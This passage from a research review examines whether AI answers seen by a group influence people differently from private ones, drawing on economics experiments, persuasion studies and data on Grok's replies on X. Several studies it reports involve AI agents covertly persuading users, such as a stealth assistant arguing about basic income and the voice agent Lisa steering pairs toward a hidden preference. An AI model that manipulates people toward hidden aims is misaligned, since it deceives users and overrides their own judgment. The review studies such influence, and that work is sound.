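In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) tested the model on 288 people in Strasbourg, mostly students. A computer paired them at random and drew a secret number between 50 and 450. Each person saw a private hint and a hint shared with their partner, both within 10 of the secret number, and then chose a number. Each person's pay depended on how close their choice was to the secret number, to their partner's choice, or to both.

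When only the secret number counted, people gave the two hints about equal weight, as they should have. When matching the partner counted for a quarter, the average weight on the shared hint was barely above one half. When matching counted for half, the weight rose to between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on the group of sessions and the stage of the experiment, but the model predicts 0.67. When only matching counted, both partners could have done very well by choosing the shared hint, but its average weight was only between 0.67 and 0.82.

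The shared hint was no more accurate than the private one, so participants must have given it extra weight because both partners could see it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 38% of them wrote, unprompted, that the shared hint was more informative about what the other person would do. But Cornand and Heinemann found that participants' choices were closer to those of someone who takes only a couple of steps in the chain of guesses about guesses than to those of someone who follows it all the way. Participants also underestimated how much the shared hint revealed about their partner's beliefs, which explained part of the gap. If people reason only this far, more precise public information always helps, even in Morris and Shin's original model.

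Inattention can weaken the effect further. In a later experiment, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) also had people decide which information to pay attention to, and again found a weaker response to public information than theory predicts (*Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*). They attribute this to limited reasoning and inattention to public announcements. Both seem likely in a family chat, where some members have muted notifications and nobody can be sure who has read what. A shared AI answer probably does get some extra weight when people want to coordinate, but less than the formula predicts.

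### A drama heard alone or in public

Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms*, studied violence against women, a subject on which neighbours' opinions matter a great deal, whereas laboratory volunteers exchange numbers with strangers. In 2013, a 57-minute audio drama in the small Mexican community of San Bartolomé Quialana told the story of a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. It told listeners that the people of Quialana believe beating women is wrong.

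Part of the community could hear the drama from a loudspeaker on top of the town hall. Within that area, Arias invited randomly chosen households to listen together at a community meeting. Hills blocked the sound in the rest of the community. Randomly chosen households there received the drama on a CD to play at home, with hints that the offer was exclusive, and the others received nothing. Interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households over the following days.

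People invited to the meeting were much more likely than those who received the CD to think that their community saw violence against women as a serious problem, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. Their own willingness to say that such violence happened in Quialana was also higher, but by about half as much, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall, Arias found that they were also 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. However, they were more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. Arias suggests that the event may have made people more aware of how common the violence was.

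The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. Arias concludes that the drama worked by changing what people thought others believed, rather than by persuading individuals. The results fit that conclusion, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest private effect. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the meeting, and although nobody talked during the drama, people could have discussed it afterwards. The meeting and the CD were also tested in different parts of the community. The two parts looked similar in housing data, but the hills, rather than random assignment, determined who could hear the loudspeaker.

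The loudspeaker alone also changed what people thought their neighbours believed, by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with households that received nothing. The meeting had a significant effect on an index of all six outcomes. The loudspeaker's effect on that index was not significant, but neither was the difference between the two effects.

### When publicity stopped people talking

On 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would cease to be legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86% of the country's currency by value, and people had until 30 December to deposit them. The government then changed the detailed rules more than fifty times in seven weeks. *When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) found widespread confusion in rural Odisha, in eastern India. About 15% of people wrongly thought the 10-rupee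 coin was being withdrawn too, and only 22% knew the weekly limit on bank withdrawals.

The researchers ran an experiment in the last days before the deadline, and their final analysis covers 225 villages. In some villages, they gave a pamphlet of official rules to every household in the chosen hamlet, which they call broadcasting. In the others, they gave it to only five households, which they call seeding. Neighbours had named these five as good at understanding and passing on information.

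In half of the conditions, the researchers also told villagers which households had the information. Each broadcast pamphlet carried a note saying that all the other households had received the same one. In the seeded villages, every household received a notice naming the five that had been given pamphlets. In the other half of the conditions, nobody was told about anyone else's pamphlet. The pamphlets contained either two facts or twenty-four.

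About three days later, interviewers tested roughly 1,080 people on 34 facts and asked how many others they had talked to about the policy in the previous three days. They also offered them a choice between an old 500-rupee note and a promise of 200 rupees, in cash or lentils, a few days later. The note was the better choice, because people could still deposit it without questions and the typical village was a 20-minute walk from a bank. Most people who refused the note believed, wrongly, that the deadline had passed.

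The table adds the estimated effects to the average for villages with five unpublicised seeds.

| Who received pamphlets | Conversations per person | Facts correct | Chose the 500-rupee note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five households, not publicised | 0.63 | 56.6% | 5.9% |
| Five households, publicised | 1.27 | 59.7% | 10.7% |
| Every household, not publicised | 1.34 | 59.4% | 12.7% |
| Every household, publicised | 0.49 | 57.5% | 6.6% |

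Publicising the five seeds raised the number of conversations by 103%, the knowledge score by 5.5% and the share of people choosing the note by 81%, all statistically significant. Publicising a broadcast reduced conversations by 63% and the share choosing the note by 48%, both significant. The knowledge score also fell by 3.2%, but this was not significant (p = 0.15).

When the researchers kept quiet about who had the pamphlets, giving them to everyone worked clearly better than giving them to five households on all three measures. When they publicised it, giving pamphlets to everyone led to 61% fewer conversations than giving them to five households. Knowledge was also 3.8% lower and the share choosing the note 39% lower, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06 and 0.10). It is therefore uncertain whether publicly giving pamphlets to everyone left people less informed,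 but it did not leave them clearly better informed, even though it used roughly ten times as many pamphlets.

### Why people stopped asking

Banerjee and colleagues think that people were afraid of looking ignorant. A man's question suggests that he read the pamphlet and didn't understand it if everyone knows he received it, but seems normal if everyone knows that only five other households did. In a separate survey of 102 people in the state of Karnataka in 2018, 85% said they had held back from asking acquaintances about the policy for fear of being judged. They had reason to worry, since 80% said that someone who asked in December, after so much publicity, would seem unintelligent.

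Two further results support this explanation. Publicising a broadcast reduced conversations most among people who were likely to understand the rules, judging by their age, occupation and similar details. They had less need to ask and, on this account, more to lose by seeming confused. However, the prediction was rough and explained only about 18% of the variation in knowledge. Publicity also did more harm when the pamphlet contained two facts than when it contained twenty-four, presumably because it is more embarrassing to ask about two simple facts than about a long list. This difference was only marginally significant.

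People probably stayed silent after a publicised broadcast partly because they saw no point in telling their neighbours what they already knew. This simpler explanation fits less well with the finding that conversations fell most among people with high predicted understanding. It also doesn't easily explain why publicising the five seeds increased conversation so much, because most of the extra talk was between people who weren't seeds. Banerjee and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every combination of causes.

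In the publicised broadcast villages, people learned the facts in the pamphlets but nothing more. The pamphlets left out local details and many of the national rules, and people elsewhere seem to have filled some of these gaps by talking.

### What might carry over to an AI answer

An AI reply in a group chat is like the publicised broadcast, because everyone receives the same text and knows that the others have it. The twelve relatives asking Meta AI separately, without telling one another, would have been closer to the unpublicised version. By analogy, the group reply should help the family act together but might discourage questions.

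The first part of this is the safer inference because theory, lab experiments and, less firmly, the evidence from Quialana support it. Knowing that everyone else saw the answer should matter most when people need to agree on something, such as a project date or whether to confront the aunt. A reply could also give relatives a shared idea of what the family now accepts, even if it changes few private opinions.

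The second part rests mainly on one experiment, and a family chat differs from those villages in ways that could make questions either easier or harder to ask. In the Karnataka survey, 96% of people thought everyone had a responsibility to understand the currency policy. Few families would think this about a chatbot's reply, so the grandmother may feel free to ask what "diastolic" means. But a question in the group chat reaches all eleven relatives, whereas a villager could ask one trusted neighbour. The result for short pamphlets also suggests that a brief, simple reply could be more embarrassing to question than a long one, though the evidence for this is weak.

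The biggest difference is that people can question an AI in private. The grandmother can open her own chat with Meta AI and ask about the reply without her relatives finding out. That could remove much of the embarrassment that seems to have silenced the villagers. But it may not replace the conversations they lost, in which neighbours shared what they knew and the pamphlet left out. Meta AI may just repeat its first answer, while a cousin who works in a pharmacy might have spotted the mistake. And if the private chat does correct a mistake, the other relatives will keep planning around the original reply unless she tells them, which means raising it in front of the whole family.

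## Is an AI more persuasive in a shared conversation than in a private one?

Researchers do not yet know whether an AI answer is more persuasive when other people can see it. They know much more about private conversations, where an AI trying to change someone's mind now does so better than expert human persuaders. In the closest comparison so far, people thought the AI had influenced their decisions about equally whether it was shared or private. That study was small, though, and the AI seems to have influenced people in different ways depending on who could hear it.

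### What an AI can do in private

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points towards their side and the AI moved people about 13, compared with people who had only chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

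The AI's lead probably came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived immediately, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

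Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued about a policy only when the subject fitted the conversation. The study gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom-built assistant. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' assistants began to argue in this way against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Eight weeks of this moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, although an index of three questions showed a slight effect. Other participants used an unmodified assistant for the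 same eight weeks and then had one chat that openly argued against their view. That chat moved support by 21 points.

The 21 points count people who changed sides on a yes-or-no version of the question, which makes the effect look much larger than Hackenburg's 13. On the original five-point scale, the same chat moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other, so the two studies found quite similar effects.

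In both studies, the researchers had told the AI to persuade. Meta AI presumably has no such instruction when the cousin asks about garlic water, and a chatbot without one may have little effect on opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who discussed an issue with a standard chatbot changed their opinion by 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot shifted towards the human's position much more than the human shifted towards the chatbot's. But those issues were matters of opinion, while the aunt's question has a factual answer, and she may give more weight to a plain statement of fact than to an argument about policy.

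### What a group answer usually lacks

When the cousin tags Meta AI, her relatives typically get one reply of perhaps eighty words. The private conversations that changed people's minds were longer and went back and forth, and the AI could respond to what one person believed.

Length matters partly because a short reply has room for only a few claims. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the passages in which the assistant covertly raised basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open chat. By their estimate, people who actually received the covert arguments moved about a fifth as far as people who had the open chat. But length was not the only difference. The covert arguments were asides in conversations about something else, whereas a tagged reply is at least about the subject the family is arguing over. Short messages can also work well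 if there are enough of them. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI wrote about 55 words at a time over around six turns, and it matched the practised debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points.

The value of the back-and-forth is easier to isolate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, compared a conversation with a single fixed message written by the same AI. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinion by 2.94 percentage points more, which made it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. The GPT-4o figures imply that the fixed message moved people by about

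2.94/0.41 ≈ 7.2 points,

and the conversation by about 10.1. Losing the dialogue therefore cost roughly 30% of the effect, and most of the persuasion survived. If a group reply worked as well on each reader as that fixed message did, two readers would be enough to outweigh one private conversation. They would have to read all of it, though, as paid participants probably do more reliably than relatives scrolling through a family chat.

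A group chat can keep some of the dialogue of a private conversation. The aunt can tag Meta AI again and object that her neighbour's blood pressure came down, and the other relatives can read the reply. A relative who shares her doubts may get almost as much out of this as she does, but one with a different doubt has to raise it in front of everyone.

Tailoring is probably the smallest loss, at least in politics. Velez and colleagues cite research that finds only modest effects from fitting messages to individual voters. Tailoring may matter more for health questions like the aunt's.

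A group also includes other people arguing, which the private experiments left out. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, nobody but the participant spoke up for the other side. In the family chat, the aunt has posted her case and may have allies. Sasaki and Inaba found that one sceptical companion made an AI less persuasive, even though the companion was also an AI.

### A short message among other people's opinions

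In one large experiment, a single message from an AI changed people's beliefs even when they read it alongside other people's views. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, ran sessions of 10 to 28 people around the 2024 US presidential election, with 1,265 participants in all. Each person rated how much they believed a political statement, for example about immigration or inflation, on a five-point scale and gave a reason. The control group then read three other participants' responses, while the treatment group read two and a message from a bot. Participants in both groups could then revise their rating.

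The bot was built on GPT-4o-mini, and Proma and colleagues told it whether the statement was true. A separate model predicted which news sources and style of argument each person would prefer, and the bot used a collection of over 70,000 news articles to write a message that fit these predictions. Participants could not reply to the bot.

People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two groups' labels, but the text and the other results make clear which is which.) The 0.25-point difference is about half a standard deviation, a large effect for one message without any dialogue.

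The bot also seems to have changed whom people listened to. After revising their ratings, participants chose three of six accounts to follow. About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, and just over half of those followed it in all three rounds. The people the treatment group followed also held more accurate beliefs. Their average error was 1.55, compared with 2.02 for the people the control group followed, on a scale from 0 (the truth) to 4 (as wrong as possible).

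Part of that second gap may come from the way Proma and colleagues calculated it. To keep the bot from improving the score, they left out the most accurate account that each person followed. This removed the bot for someone who followed it, leaving both humans, but it removed the most accurate human for someone in the control group. If a control participant followed people with errors of 0, 2 and 4, for example, leaving out the best one raises the average error from 2 to 3. The control group's score would therefore look worse even if both groups had chosen people in the same way.

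The experiment shows that an AI can compete with humans at persuading people who hear from both. It doesn't show whether the humans' presence made the AI more or less persuasive, because no group received the bot's message without the other responses. The bot also wrote a separate message for each person, so participants weren't all reading the same answer, as the twelve relatives would be. And the bot always had the correct answer, and a human given the same answer might have done as well.

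### A voice agent at the table, at the edge and in private

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*. They recruited 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners for video calls with Lisa, a GPT-4o voice agent shown as a cartoon figure. Speech itself does not prevent persuasion, since private spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions in every version tested in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026).

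Each pair played consultants to a fictional high school and had 12 to 15 minutes for each of three tasks: inventing signature pizzas, planning a course on global citizenship, and deciding which rooms should come first in a school on Mars. The researchers gave one person a flexible starting preference and the other a strong one. Lisa also had a preference, hidden from the pair, and subtly nudged them towards it. In the Mars task, one person leaned towards gyms and mental health spaces, the other insisted on science labs, and Lisa pushed for cultural and creative spaces.

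Each pair did every task with a different arrangement:

- **At the table.** Lisa appeared alongside the two people at the same size. It could raise its hand with an audible ping, or start talking when both had been silent for three seconds.
- **At the edge.** Lisa appeared smaller and to one side. It could hear the discussion and raise its hand, but could speak only after someone had pressed a button to invite it in. Either person could send it back at any time.
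- **In private rooms.** Lisa was absent from the main call. Each person could leave to talk to it alone, and it had heard neither the main discussion nor the other person's private conversation.

After each task, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much Lisa had influenced the final decision. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two arrangements across 18 pairs has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

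2.8/√18 ≈ 0.66

standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the differences within pairs.

The recordings and interviews show more contrast than the ratings do. When Lisa was at the table or at the edge, pairs openly disagreed with it, asked it to justify itself and discussed its biases. The person with the stronger preference usually challenged it first, and the other then joined in. Partners also supported each other. One participant noticed that Lisa kept taking her side, worried that her partner would feel outnumbered by "me and this AI thing", and began to support her partner's ideas more explicitly.

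But politeness gave Lisa more chances to push its own view. Pairs who had ignored its raised hand while they were talking often invited it to speak at the next lull. They asked it for a sanity check even when they already agreed. Several said they had been more polite to Lisa than they would have been alone. One explained that her partner was watching and that people fear "the judgment of other humans".

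That remark helps fill a gap in the conformity experiments. Participants in Venerina and colleagues' study felt little pressure from an AI, but they had no other participants with them. Johnson and colleagues' participants felt some pressure from the other human to be civil to an AI. The aunt may hesitate to call Meta AI's reply rubbish in front of her family, even though she would happily do so in a private chat.

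The button at the edge had a limited effect because most pairs invited Lisa in early, often out of curiosity about its raised hand, and left it at the table for the rest of the discussion. Either person could send it away with a click, but the other might object, and participants sometimes gave in to avoid friction. Group members may therefore avoid a control that is open to all of them because using it means disagreeing with someone. The same could be true of the setting that stops people from tagging Meta AI in a WhatsApp group.

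### How steering went unnoticed in private

In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa. If they didn't like what it said, they left. They usually arrived with a specific question and accepted an answer that seemed relevant and agreed with them, which made it easy for Lisa to slip in its own agenda. One participant asked whether cooking together could create a sense of kinship. Lisa praised the idea without really answering, and suggested that students could also trace how a spice had travelled to their plate. This served its hidden aim of teaching students to see humanity as one connected system. Another pair had agreed to focus on cultural experiences, but they came back from their private rooms talking about trade, which influenced the rest of their discussion.

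People also used Lisa against each other. In one pair, one person asked it how to win their partner over, while the partner asked for an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". When participants returned to the call, they often repeated only what supported their own preference, and sometimes said that Lisa had endorsed their view when it may not have. Their partners had no way to check, and neither does a family when a relative writes "I asked ChatGPT and it agrees with me". If the AI replies in the group chat, anyone can reread what it said.

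This makes the equal ratings of influence hard to interpret. If people failed to notice Lisa's steering in the private rooms, they would have rated its influence there too low. At the table, they saw the steering and talked about it, so they may have rated its influence too high. Lisa could therefore have had more real influence in private. It could also have had more in the shared arrangements, which gave it more opportunities to speak.

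The questionnaire results only partly support the idea that company makes people more careful. Participants with strong preferences reported looking out for errors more when Lisa was at the edge than when it was in private rooms. In the text, Johnson and colleagues report no such difference between the table and the private rooms, although a figure caption suggests there was one. Participants with flexible preferences, whom one would most expect an AI to sway, showed no significant differences.

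The three arrangements also differed in several ways at once. Moving Lisa to a private room removed the audience, but it also gave people more control and left Lisa without any information about the discussion. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that any of these changes could explain why people behaved differently. The researchers assigned participants their preferences and did not measure participants' own beliefs before and after, so the study provides little evidence of lasting persuasion. The private condition was also private for only a few minutes, because both people knew they would soon have to report back to a partner.

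### Using an AI while a partner watches

A second small study separates the effect of working with a partner from the effect of sharing an AI. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) gave ten pairs of computer science students three programming problems, with 17 minutes for each. The students worked on one problem alone with an AI, one with their partner and a shared AI, and one with their partner while each had an AI that talked only to them. The AI mostly gave hints rather than full solutions.

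| | Alone with an AI | Pair, personal AIs | Pair, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions used | 83% | 45% | 67% |
| Final code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions first (out of 7) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Sub-tasks completed (out of 3) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Students relied on the AI's code much less when they had a partner, and sharing the AI with that partner made almost no difference. The estimate for students working alone is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4% to 67%, but the difference from both kinds of pair was statistically significant. However, one pair who barely talked to each other took 56% of their code from the AI, which one of them attributed to habit.

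Sharing the AI affected how responsible students felt. One said that if someone could see her prompts, she would try to understand the code before pasting it. Yet pairs used the shared AI's suggestions more often than the personal AIs' suggestions. Students found the personal AIs disruptive because they interrupted the conversation and left the two partners with different information. A reply that both people can see may have more influence because it becomes part of their conversation, while a private reply competes with the conversation for attention.

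Daryanto and colleagues counted a suggestion as "used" if the students put it into their code, discussed it with each other, or asked the AI a follow-up question. Two people looking at the same suggestion can easily discuss it, and may then reject it. The higher figure for the shared AI is therefore better evidence of attention than of persuasion. Code also differs from most things people ask about in a group chat, because students can run it to see whether it works.

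### Public and private messages in an older group chat

Before ChatGPT existed, Do, Kong and colleagues compared public and private messages from a bot in a group chat (*How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, 2022). They put 185 people into 42 groups of strangers and asked each group to agree on a slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, the bot sent a scripted message encouraging whoever had contributed least. In some groups everyone could see the message, while in others only the recipient could. The message either named that person or addressed everyone.

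Do and colleagues found that people contributed less evenly when a bot named individuals publicly than when it named them privately or publicly addressed the whole group. They had expected public naming to work better than addressing the whole group, because the others would be watching. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything, was 0.19 with public naming, 0.11 with private naming and 0.10 with public messages to everyone. Participants also found private messages less embarrassing. In the groups where the bot named people publicly, 20 participants mentioned embarrassment or withdrawal as a drawback, while nine mentioned pressure to respond as an advantage.

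Ratings of the bot's social influence did not differ significantly between public and private messages. This matches Johnson and colleagues' result but has similar weaknesses, since there were only seven groups in each condition and influence was rated rather than measured directly. The bot's messages also encouraged people to talk and did not argue for any slogan. The study is more useful as a warning against singling people out. A reply from Meta AI that says garlic water can't replace tablets addresses the whole family, but one that begins by correcting the aunt by name might make her leave the conversation.

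### Talking to a chatbot before the discussion

Private and shared conversations also affect each other, since people can consult an AI alone and then talk to others. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, studied this sequence with 83 students. Each student first discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. One version always disagreed with the student, another always agreed, and a third gave arguments for both sides. The student then discussed the same question by text with someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. This person disagreed at first and gradually moved towards a consensus.

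After talking to the disagreeing chatbot, 59% of students changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced version and 33% for the agreeing one. The paper's summary says the disagreeing chatbot changed significantly more minds than either of the others, but the paper's tests support this only for the comparison with the balanced one. Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, so an AI can apparently change people's minds without winning their trust.

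Students also carried the chatbot's manner into their conversation with a person. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the human, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the disagreeing one. The statistics probably overstate the certainty of this result, because they treat the 502 exchanges as independent when each student contributed about six. If the effect is real, a private conversation with an AI can influence a group even if no one mentions it. For example, someone whose chatbot has agreed with her all morning may be easier to get along with at a family lunch, and perhaps quicker to go along with a relative who is wrong.

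Song and colleagues did not test whether these changes of mind lasted through the discussion. They compared students' positions before and after the chatbot, and the conversation with the human ended only when both sides agreed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured opinions at the start, after private reflection and after a group discussion. Before the discussion, people who reflected with an AI had changed their views slightly more than the control group. By the end, the total change was almost the same: 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with a static alternative and 0.79 in the control group.

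In that experiment, the AI made some of the change happen earlier but did not increase the total. The same could happen in the family. If the aunt asks Meta AI about garlic water on her own in the morning, she may already be partly persuaded when she joins the group chat, and her relatives will think their arguments persuaded her.

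## How far do AI answers posted in public travel?

Anyone on X can read Grok's replies, but in the spring of 2025 the typical reply appeared on a screen fewer than fifty times, which is closer to the reach of a big family chat than a broadcast. A small number of replies reach far more people, and researchers know much less about those. Most of the evidence on public answers comes from X because researchers can collect its public threads but can't see inside other people's WhatsApp groups.

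### The typical reply

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, when X first let users tag Grok in threads, to 28 May. They matched each reply with the post that had asked for it, producing 169,137 pairs. X showed the median reply 44 times, and it received no likes, replies or reposts. Fewer than 44 people may have read it, because people scroll past much of what appears on their screens.

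Most of Grok's replies are hard to come across. About 80% of requests to Grok were themselves replies inside an existing thread, so its answers appeared even deeper in the thread. The median request also came late, more than five hours after the thread began, although Grok then answered in less than three minutes.

The posts people asked about had far larger audiences. Those that never received a correction from other users averaged about 957,000 impressions. A few viral posts raise that average, so it isn't directly comparable with the median of 44, but the gap is still very large. Most people who saw a doubtful claim probably never saw what Grok wrote about it. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public intervention.

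### The rare reply that spreads

A median describes the middle reply, so it doesn't reflect how popular the top replies are. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 replies get 44 impressions each and the last one gets 2 million. The median is still 44, but the average is about 2,044, and the most popular reply accounts for 98% of all impressions. The total effect of Grok's replies depends on the average, so a few replies like this could matter more than all the others together.

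Bobek and colleagues plot the full distribution but give no figures for its upper end. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) provide better numbers in *@GrokSet*. They collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025 and compared Grok's replies with people's, leaving out the post that started each thread.

| Average per reply | Grok | People |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 38.8 | 54.5 |
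| Reposts | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Quotes | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Replies received | 2.55 | 4.48 |

An average of 38.8 likes and a median of zero can both be right if a few replies collect most of the likes. The margin of error gives a rough idea of how uneven the distribution is. It was 2.06 likes either way, for about 400,000 Grok replies, which implies a standard deviation of

2.06/1.96 × √400,000 ≈ 665 likes,

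or 17 times the average. Likes would be this uneven if one reply in 300 got about 11,500 of them and the rest got none. The real distribution is surely less extreme than that, but some of Grok's replies must have been very popular.

Reposts and quotes are the best measures of onward spread, because they put a reply in front of new people. Grok's replies got about as many reposts as people's did, and perhaps more quotes, although the margins of error for quotes overlap slightly. People can also quote a reply to mock it. The clearest difference was in discussion, with Grok's posts drawing about 37% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation, but only about 8% fewer likes. Readers seem fairly willing to pass on what Grok writes, but less inclined to argue with it than with what people write.

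These averages are probably too high for Grok's replies as a whole. Migliarini and colleagues found the conversations through a search tool, which they warn may have favoured busy or controversial threads.

X's counters also miss screenshots. A screenshot of a reply leaves out the thread, any objections in it, and any later correction. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Community Note, a correction written by X's users, that spread as a screenshot before other users had finished rating it. The note wrongly implied that the broadcaster MSNBC had misrepresented a protest video. A mistaken Grok reply could spread the same way, but nobody seems to have counted how often that happens.

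There are no comparable impression figures for 2026, and some conditions have changed. Grok was new to X's threads in the spring of 2025, and more than three quarters of the people in Bobek and colleagues' sample asked it only one question. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. That would reduce the number of replies, but not necessarily how many people see each one.

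### Grok usually answers before other users do

Community Notes is X's main system for correcting posts. Volunteers write a note, other volunteers rate it, and X displays it under the post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, while people who asked Grok to verify something did so after a median of six hours.

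Wack and Warren repeated the comparison with newer data. They sampled 10% of the posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", and checked which of the questioned posts had received notes by October.

| | March–May 2025 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that people asked Grok about | 69,157 | 29,294 |
| Received any note | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| Received a note that X displayed | 0.9% | 3.3% |
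| Of those, Grok was asked before the note appeared | 85.7% | 94.3% |

The rise in notes may not be a trend, because the 2025 sample includes jokes and requests for pictures, while the 2026 sample covers only fact-checking requests. Among the 2025 posts that people asked Grok to verify, 2.2% received a displayed note, which is much closer to the 2026 figure. The percentages in the last row are probably too low in both periods, because each team had only a sample of requests and could have missed an earlier one.

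In 2026, the median displayed Community Note appeared 7.3 hours after the first sampled request to Grok, which typically answered within a minute. Grok's reply may therefore be the only fact-check in the thread for several hours. If the reply is wrong, there is no official correction on X yet, though few people are likely to see the mistake. Once the note is displayed, it appears under the original post, where everyone who still comes across the claim can see it.

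Most posts on X never get a Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the news-rating company NewsGuard found no displayed note for 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so Community Notes can't confirm that a post is accurate, whereas Grok may tell someone who doubts an accurate post that it is true. Wack and Warren found that, of the questioned posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them.

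Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, described a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used earlier data to estimate how many notes X users would have requested, written and rated without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, users did less of all three than estimated. Other changes during those months may have contributed to the difference, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to receive a helpful note.

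An AI can reach a much larger audience by writing the notes itself, which X has allowed since September 2025. According to Indicator, the AI-written share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes over three months. Raters with different political views rated these notes more favourably than human-written notes on the same posts. AI-written notes can appear under posts with millions of views, but only after volunteers approve them, whereas nobody checks a Grok reply before it is posted.

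### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected every English-language fact-checking request they could identify between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, two assistants that X users can tag. The 1.67 million requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both assistants rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often.

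On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, which shows that many of these posts were hard to rate, even for professionals. Two ratings can also differ without one being "true" and the other "false", so Grok wasn't necessarily wrong about nearly half of the posts. When Renault and colleagues compared the two assistants with each other, the assistants agreed on 52.6% of posts, flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%, and disagreed more mildly on the remaining third or so.

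A revised version of the study, which Wack and Warren summarise, is more favourable to Grok. It covers slightly fewer requests, about 1.56 million, and has a larger sample of 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But Renault and colleagues earlier found that the versions of Grok available to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the one replying on X, so results for a model don't always carry over to the public assistant.

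Wack and Warren compared 600 of Grok's verdicts from 2026 with Perplexity's. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be, because two assistants that search the same web pages can repeat the same mistake.

Readers who want to check an answer often have little information to start from. Only 30% of Grok's answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

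### One fake video and 312 answers

Grok does worse when news is breaking and nobody has checked the facts yet. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, covers the first days of the war in June 2025. DFRLab identified about 130,000 posts from 12 to 15 June in which Grok discussed the conflict. Nearly half were about whether something was true or genuine.

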